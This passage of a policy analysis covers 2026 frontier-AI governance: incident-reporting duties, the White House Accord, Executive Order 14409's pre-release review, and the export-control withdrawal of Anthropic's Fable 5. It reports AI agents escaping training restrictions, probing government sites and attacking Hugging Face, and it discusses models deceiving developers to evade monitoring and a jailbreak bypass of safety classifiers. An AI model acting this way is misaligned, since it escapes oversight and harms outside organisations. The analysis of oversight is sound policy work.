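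OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, when an agent got past its internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

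The known harm consisted of intrusions into computer systems, not deaths or injuries. The incidents happened during the developers' own tests and training, so vetting customers more carefully or filtering their requests would not have helped.

### Which reporting duties applied

SB 53 was the only one of the three state frontier laws in force during these incidents. It limits critical safety incidents to four kinds:

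- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually happened;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

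The fourth kind is the only one that plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack. The agents used an unauthorised message board and attacked a real company, but investigators would have to establish whether they had deceived OpenAI. OpenAI might argue that the attack took place during a hacking test. California could reply that the test was not designed to make agents deceive their developer. If the reporting duty applied, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August.

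The argument that Anthropic had to report its incidents is weaker if its models simply attacked targets that a badly configured test let them reach. A developer whose models accidentally break into several companies may therefore owe California no report. Outsiders would struggle to check whether a company had filed one, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests.

The EU's reporting duty is wider in one respect, because it can apply even when nobody is hurt. Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. If the Act covered the model involved in the Hugging Face attack, the first report would have been due by 25 July. The September training incident would be harder to include because Article 2(8) exempts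 development work before a model enters service.

The European Commission could not fine companies for breaching these duties until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the July attack. It had promised that, until then, it would treat companies that signed the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet fully implemented it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Accord covers both training and deployment, so its promises apply to a model before release. It sets out four layers of oversight:

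1. **Internal controls** that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop it from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that assesses the same controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

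The first layer describes the kind of failure that happened in July. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor sets a common testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, and two auditors could judge similar controls by different standards.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force and representatives of the six signatories agreed on some, with SpaceX attending for Elon Musk's AI business. CNA (2026) reports most of the dates below. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) also covers the risk roadmaps and identifies several gaps.

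| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | When the auditor must finish an audit |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models in "critical areas" and prevent unexpected access to other systems | Which areas count as critical |
| 31 December 2026 | Prepare roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks | How detailed they must be |
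| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | When the safeguards must be fully working |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

A signatory that misses a deadline faces no clear penalty. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the December meeting "adds heft" to the agreement but still called it nonbinding. The deadlines do make failure easier to see. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, journalists, investors and the task force can ask why.

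Laws that are not specific to AI might apply if a company lied about its progress. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. A company that openly admitted it was late would probably face neither, so these laws encourage companies to disclose delays more than to avoid them.

Federal policy on unreleased models currently depends on voluntary cooperation. The Accord is voluntary, though its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The June executive order on cyber testing is also voluntary, and Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that any regulations would have to come from Congress.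 Tam describes bipartisan bills that would require independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before deployment and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law.

The Accord's four layers also don't require a company to tell the government or a victim about an incident. The internal team and the auditors report to the company's board. If another company's agents broke into Hugging Face in January 2027, that company could have met every December milestone without promising to warn Hugging Face.

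## Who decides which organisations get the most capable models?

A developer that does not want to release a model to everyone can still give it to selected organisations. In April 2026 developers chose these organisations themselves. In June the US government asked OpenAI to restrict a launch, and in August officials finished a framework under which the government and the developer would choose a model's first users together. The framework is voluntary and the White House has kept it private. Congress has passed no law on the subject.

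### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 instead of releasing its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It said, as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Selected organisations would use Mythos to repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

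Anthropic listed the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could scan both their own systems and open-source code. According to Fortune (2026), partners were to share what they learned with the wider industry. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, many of which could not have paid for large-scale scanning themselves.

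Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations on 2 June, and each had to meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic said it had first spent several weeks working with its existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government.

OpenAI had a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often included their major business customers. There are good reasons for a developer to choose who gets access, since it knows the model best and can cut off a partner quickly. But it also has a commercial interest in the choice, and a security firm that Anthropic left out would have had little legal ground to object, even if its larger rivals CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were included.

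Federal officials at first wanted wider access to Mythos. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and other officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April, and that the administration pressed to let more federal agencies test their networks with the model.

### Testing before release

The government could already examine unreleased models with their developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, tests models under agreements with the developers. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

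CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its testing agreements on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

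As NIST describes them, these agreements cover testing and research and give the government no say over who may use a model afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

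President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. Officials had reportedly briefed the leading developers in advance and invited their chief executives to the signing, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Section 2 is mostly about defence. Under clause 2(c)(iii), officials are to make it easier for agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure to get AI security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The examples in the Federal Register text are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are very different from Glasswing's launch partners. Government involvement could therefore widen access as well as restrict it.

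Clause 2(d) created a clearinghouse where companies and agencies work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The White House launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle.

Section 3 deals with new models. Its main clauses work as follows.

Under clause 3(a) of the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what score on a classified hacking test makes a model a covered frontier model. The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War. CAISI does not appear in the order, despite its 40 evaluations. Its parent, NIST, has a consulting role in section 3 as a whole but is not listed for this decision. Developers have no procedure for contesting the result, and under clause 5(c) the order creates no rights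 enforceable in court.

**Clause 3(b)(i): asking whether a model is covered.** A developer can approach the government about a model while it is still under development.

Clause 3(b)(ii) lets the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The order counts back from that planned partner release, although news reports usually describe the period as 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, 61 days before the public. The order does not explain how to count the days if a developer skips the partner stage. Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property are to protect the model while officials have it.

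Under Clause 3(b)(iii), developers can work with the government to select the organisations that get early access as trusted partners. The stated aims are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. The clause does not cover disagreements between the two sides. Because the arrangement is voluntary, OpenAI could legally include a particular bank even if officials objected.

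**Clause 3(c): no mandatory licence.** Nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models.

Three days later Trump signed a separate memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. So the government both reviews these models and wants to use them. An official who wants a new model might hesitate to delay it, or might be tempted to use the review to bargain for better terms.

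### The gated launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's statement and a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. The post began "Bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could.

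On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and the model came out the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the government had worked closely with OpenAI before the launch, and that Google later said it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

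The restriction lasted 13 days, less than half of the 30 days in the order. But the order's framework, due on 1 August, did not exist yet. On 29 July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, still listed the review process and the definition of a frontier model among the open questions. OpenAI was following a request from officials who had no published criteria to apply.

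It is also unclear how much the government controlled the list of partners. In its statement, OpenAI said only that it shared the names. In mid-July two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the latest models. One of them expected future programmes like Glasswing and Daybreak to need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

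One of CNBC's sources said that the White House would use Gold Eagle to decide which companies could get new models. The public record gives this little support. The White House (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a system for receiving, checking and repairing software flaws. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that the pre-release framework belongs to a different section of the order and that the Gold Eagle announcement does not affect it. But Gold Eagle does use restricted models. According to CyberScoop, a senior official told reporters that it would search for flaws with closed models, including Mythos. Organisations that want to benefit from these models might therefore have to deal with the government, even if it never approves a customer list.

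| Date in 2026 | Release | Who chose the users | The government's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations | Anthropic | No reported part in the choice |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview, to about 150 more | Anthropic | Worked with Anthropic beforehand |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6, to a small group | OpenAI, though CNBC's sources describe a larger government role | Asked for the limit and received the names |
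| 9 July | GPT-5.6, to the public | Open to all | Gave a "green light", according to Axios |
| From August | Covered models, if the developer takes part | Developer and government together | Helps to choose trusted partners |

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, staff from several technology companies went to the White House to go over the framework. Although only the order's benchmark and threshold are classified, an official told Axios that the administration had no duty to broadcast everything unclassified, including the framework.

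What outsiders know comes from unnamed people whom the companies or the government had briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition.
- The framework excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
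- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.
- Companies should submit models that are close to launch, not early versions.
- During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access.

This definition differs from the order's. Clause 3(a) depends on hacking ability alone, so a closed model and an open one with the same score would both qualify. "National security risks" could also cover help with biological weapons, which the order's benchmark does not measure. The framework may use the NSA's secret threshold as its measure of risk, but nobody outside the process can check whether it does.

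It is also unclear whose employees the limits cover. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, thinks a company's own staff could make only limited use of the model during the review. If so, the framework would be a rare, though voluntary, federal restriction on a developer's internal use of its models. But the order mentions insider risk only as a condition on the government's access, so the limits might instead apply to officials, to prevent leaks of the company's secrets.

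Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), citing three unnamed people, also report in Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the vetting would focus on top US models such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. "Lower-cost" describes the open models as a group and is not a condition of the exemption, so an expensive open-weight model would be exempt, and a cheap closed one could be covered if it was capable enough. The exemption matters less for Chinese developers of open models, who were unlikely to volunteer them for an NSA review, than for American companies that publish weights, because it removes any expectation that those companies will wait 30 days.

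*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reviewed the framework on 13 October, before the White House had published it. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, listed the framework's coverage, readership and effect on sharing models with foreign governments as unresolved. There is no sign that it has been published or revised since. Officials and companies set dates for controls and auditors at the 3 December meeting on the White House Accord, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) does not mention the framework.

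The Accord does not appear to replace the June framework either. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) treats the Accord as a turn from government scrutiny towards what Trump called "self-policing", but the Accord covers companies' internal controls and has no rules on early access or the choice of partners. A company that signed it could still take its next model through the June framework.

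### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the arrangement de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and argues that nobody knows how to get a licence. It claims that even the administration does not seem to know which safety practices would satisfy it.

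Both rely on what happened between the order and the GPT-5.6 launch. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and it lifted the controls on 30 June. Between those dates, OpenAI accepted the government's request. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic and that the controls are an implicit threat to every developer.

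The administration says that companies choose whether to take part and when to release their models. The wording of the order supports this, and a developer would not break the order by launching a covered model without telling anyone. WilmerHale also treats whether, when and on what terms to take part as real decisions for its clients.

The Center for American Progress calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of clause 3(c). That is a fair criticism of the administration's promises but probably not of the legal text. The clause only rules out reading *section 3* as authority for a licence. Clause 5(a) preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, which would include export control. The government can therefore keep section 3 voluntary and still use those powers to block a particular model, which gives its requests force.

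A formal licensing system usually has a ban on acting without permission, published conditions, a decision by a named authority and a way to appeal. The arrangement for frontier models seems to have something like a decision, at least for GPT-5.6, but it has no general ban. It also lacks the published conditions and appeal that protect applicants in a licensing system. A company that the government refused a licence could ask a court whether the refusal followed the rules, but a company that agreed to a request has nothing to challenge.

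The main question is what would happen to a developer that refused, and there is little evidence on it. Altman's post shows that OpenAI would have preferred an open launch, but a company can reluctantly agree to a reasonable request. OpenAI might also have wanted to avoid blame if criminals had used GPT-5.6 in its first weeks, or to stay on good terms with a large customer. No document shows that officials threatened OpenAI. If a developer launched a model as capable as Mythos against the government's wishes and suffered no consequences, the administration's account would become much more convincing. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service does not call the system a licence, but it suggests that Congress might look at how the action against Anthropic affects other companies' compliance.

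The evidence fits "pressure to comply" better than "licensing". The government influenced one major launch and reportedly wanted a say in later ones, and the companies had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. This gave the government a lot of power without published rules, but less than it would have if every release required its permission.

### What the critics want instead

Critics who agree on the description want different things. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the result would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write rules. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it would require disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress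 to override the decision.

Its main concern is favouritism. Under secret rules, a president could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic one, or delay one company's model while clearing a competitor's. These cases are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that the administration has done either. The choice of partners needs more scrutiny than the 30-day review because it gives some organisations an advantage over others, whereas the review delays everybody's access equally.

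Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight out of the national security agencies, arguing that it "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". But the NSA probably has more expertise in hacking than any civilian agency, and a detailed public account of a model's abilities could help attackers. A civilian agency could run the process and publish its procedures while the NSA kept the test itself secret.

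### Does secrecy favour the biggest companies?

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy strengthens the largest developers while others work without knowing the rules. Smaller and open-source companies had generally not been part of the White House's discussions.

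The evidence for unequal *information* is good. Three of the largest developers commented on the draft, and one of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room. However, a White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three. Nvidia also took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and its chief executive is a prominent supporter of open models. Nvidia may therefore have spoken for open models, but it is one of the world's most valuable companies, not a small laboratory.

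This affects some companies more than others. A start-up with a closed model slightly behind the leaders and 12 months of cash could not look up whether its next model would count as state-of-the-art, what security it would need during a review, or whom to contact. Clause 3(b)(i) lets it ask, but the large companies already know the answers and can plan around them. If the start-up then had to wait 30 days to launch, it would use up a twelfth of its cash, while a company with many other products would barely be affected.

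People briefed on the framework told Axios that many developers with less advanced systems would probably fall outside it, and open models are exempt. So far the restrictions have affected the incumbents. Anthropic lost sales of its best models for more than two weeks, and OpenAI delayed a launch. Some of Nolan's sources think the open-model exemption will help companies that are trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles.

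Others worry that the exemption will do the opposite, because customers might prefer closed models that look "government-approved". A hospital might well choose a model that the NSA had examined over one that nobody had, even if the examination was only about hacking. This depends on whether companies can advertise that their model was reviewed, which the confidentiality rules might prevent. There are no published sales figures that would show an effect either way.

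Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has also warned against letting companies use safety as a reason to lobby for rules that would act as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The six signatories of the Accord have since agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for auditing standards, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). Standards that the largest developers helped to design could suit their own way of working, even unintentionally.

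Publishing the framework would remove most of the information advantage with little harm to security. The White House could keep the benchmark and the threshold secret and still tell everyone how to submit a model, who reviews it, how long each stage takes and how it chooses trusted partners. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly wrote of the framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Publication would not help a start-up pay for a 30-day wait or make a small security firm a trusted partner, but the firm could at least find out why it had been left out.

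## What happened when the United States ordered a public model withdrawn?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide that evening, and most customers did not get them back until 1 July. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

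Export control law mainly concerns goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country or reach a foreigner. No court has decided whether it covers a foreigner who types questions to a model on an American server.

### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Like the later versions, they were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale, and Anthropic described it as a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use". Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

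Fable's main protection was a set of filters, called classifiers, that looked for dangerous cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would in most cases reach only harmless material. Anthropic made this safety margin wider than in any earlier launch. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

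Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unblocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had said at launch that somebody would probably find one eventually.

On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that the tests showed to be unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

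Around 11 June, security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way round Fable's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed their findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not give specific details of the national security concern. The government never published the letter, but Bloomberg printed the text four days later.

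### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Under the letter's terms, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans. The letter applied to foreign nationals, which in the export rules means people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. It covered them inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic.

Anthropic didn't know which of its users were foreign. The R Street Institute points out that customers sign up with an email address and a form that doesn't ask for nationality. Location is not a reliable guide to nationality. If Anthropic had blocked every foreign internet address, it would have cut off an American on holiday in Paris and kept serving a French student in Boston. Someone in Moscow could also have used a virtual private network to appear to be in Ohio.

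The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It could in principle have asked every customer for a passport or residence card, but not in time to comply that Friday evening. Even a perfect check would have left a gap, because the order did not stop Americans from sending Fable's answers to people abroad.

Mythos 5 was easier to bring back because Anthropic already knew which organisations used it. On 26 June the government let the company restore it to some US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It is unclear whether their foreign employees could use it.

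Anthropic's foreign Mythos partners had to wait longer. Just Security reports that several allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find flaws in critical systems, and the order treated them no better than it treated Russia. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight". A week earlier, Trump's memorandum on AI and national security had told US agencies to make sure that no company could cut them off in this way.

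The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that developers and their customers now had to consider checking users' nationality. A developer with such checks could obey a similar order without shutting down, but it would have to collect identity documents from millions of people who had done nothing suspicious.

### The terms of the return

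Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them before they caused harm, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

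Anthropic's own list was more specific. It promised to:

- give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication;
- set up teams and provide computing power for joint security research;
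- work with the government and its competitors on a voluntary industry standard.

Some of this continued work that Anthropic was already doing. Ten days before the letter, Executive Order 14409 had left early access up to each developer, and Anthropic's promise was also formally voluntary. But the company announced it on the day the ban ended, so it is hard to tell how freely it chose.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also makes Fable interrupt harmless coding and debugging work more often. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, the case for an emergency ban looks weaker, although Anthropic has not said whether the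 researchers reached this view before or after the letter.

Anthropic also started drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could use them in a real attack, and how easily others could discover them. A shared scale might have narrowed the disagreement in June, when the government and Anthropic were arguing about the same report without an agreed way to measure severity.

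### Two accounts of the failure

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side, saying that the researchers had shown a grave weakness that could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws that weaker models could also find.

Anthropic supported its account by giving the same tasks to other models. Several matched what Fable had done in the report, including older and cheaper Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Commerce put no similar controls on any of them, and Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that it reportedly had no plans to. If Anthropic's tests were right, a foreign user who lost Fable on Friday evening could have got the same help from GPT-5.5 that night. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself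 and had a lot to gain from the result.

Officials could reply that they were worried about the capabilities Fable's safeguards blocked. Defeating all of those safeguards would give someone a model close to Mythos, whereas doing the same to GPT-5.5 would only give them GPT-5.5. A small weakness in Fable would therefore be a more serious warning than the same weakness in another model. The Next Web also mentions unconfirmed reports, from anonymous sources, that officials feared a China-linked group would gain access to Mythos this way.

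This reply is more convincing for Fable than for Mythos. Mythos partners already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's filters gave them nothing new. The government must have had some other reason to cut off a vetted British bank or a foreign engineer at Anthropic, and it has not published that reason.

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. But two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not its only concern. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, but Bove cites a Politico report that officials had first asked it to withdraw Fable voluntarily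 and that Amodei resisted. That report supports Sacks's claim that the order was a last resort, though it doesn't show that the danger justified the order.

### The "is informed" letter and section 744.22

Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which its Bureau of Industry and Security administers. An "is informed" letter is a notice under the EAR that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires.

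Commerce has used such letters fairly often for computer chips. It might, for example, privately tell a chip maker that sales to a certain Chinese customer now require a licence, and publish a general rule later. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented. The order barred every foreigner from a product that had needed no licence the day before.

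The section that Lutnick cited makes the order's breadth harder to defend. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, section 744.22 deals with military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It doesn't cover civilian users in countries such as Norway. The letter also did not identify the military-intelligence uses that the two models supported.

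The government's best answer is probably that a provider that can't recognise Russian intelligence officers among its customers can be sure of excluding them only by excluding everyone. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would need a preventive argument of this kind, and that its success would depend on whether Fable's safeguards worked. The argument also has no obvious limit, since most online services can't recognise these officers either.

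Lutnick also cited a provision of the 2018 Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This seems a more natural basis for rules about a frontier model because it doesn't depend on a list of countries or on military intelligence. But it still allows Commerce to control only exports, so the government would have to show that using Fable involves an export.

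### Is a reply from a model an export?

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. For example, an American firm that shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in Texas is treated as having exported them to China.

The main legal question is therefore what counts as a release. Rozenshtein separates three things Commerce might have meant to control: the model's weights, particular dangerous answers, and any use of the running model. The people in this table are invented, and the last column follows Anthropic's description of the order.

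| Person | Control on the weights | Control on dangerous answers | Control on any use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French engineer in San Francisco who works with the weights | Covered | Covered for such answers | Covered |
| The same engineer with a green card | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| French student in Boston who chats with Fable | Not covered | Covered for such answers | Covered |
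| Canadian lawyer in Toronto who chats with Fable | Not covered | Covered for such answers | Covered |

A control on the weights has the firmest legal basis, because anyone who holds them has the whole model. It would not have affected nearly all customers, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when people use Fable. But it would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein warns that this could have barred some of the people needed to fix the weakness.

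Anthropic understood the order as a control on any use, which is the hardest version to defend. A user sees only the text of an answer, not the model's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review finds support in a rule the Bureau adopted in 2016 for the view that this is not a release. The Bureau explained that merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The Bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

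Commerce could answer that models are different because a foreign laboratory could use distillation to obtain part of what the weights contain. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a model's answers to object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can, with effort, reconstruct something like the source from it. If the possibility of extracting the technology does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make a model's answers one.

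Distillation also takes a very large number of questions. The risk of it might justify limiting customers who send millions of them, but it gives little reason to treat one lawyer's question about a contract as a transfer of the model.

The government could also focus on the models' answers. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, such as some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some of what a model writes, and nobody disputes that a model releases its answers to the user. A detailed plan for a controlled hacking tool might therefore be an export, but a poem would not be. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not any kind of answer, and did not specify which controlled items the models could help to produce. It also applied to answers the models had not yet written, which looks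 like the potential access the Bureau excluded in 2016.

### The exception for widely disseminated software

Under Section 734.7, the export regulations do not cover software that is already widely disseminated. The Harvard Law Review calls this exclusion a plausible defense for Anthropic. The exclusion is based partly on free speech, since the government has little justification for requiring licenses for information that anyone can get.

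Fable is hard to classify as a public model. Anthropic sold it to the public worldwide for three days and said that the order recalled a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". When the company went public in November, it counted about 40 million customers, so the larger figure may include people who use other companies' products built on Claude. But nobody outside Anthropic received a copy of the software, only the answers it produced.

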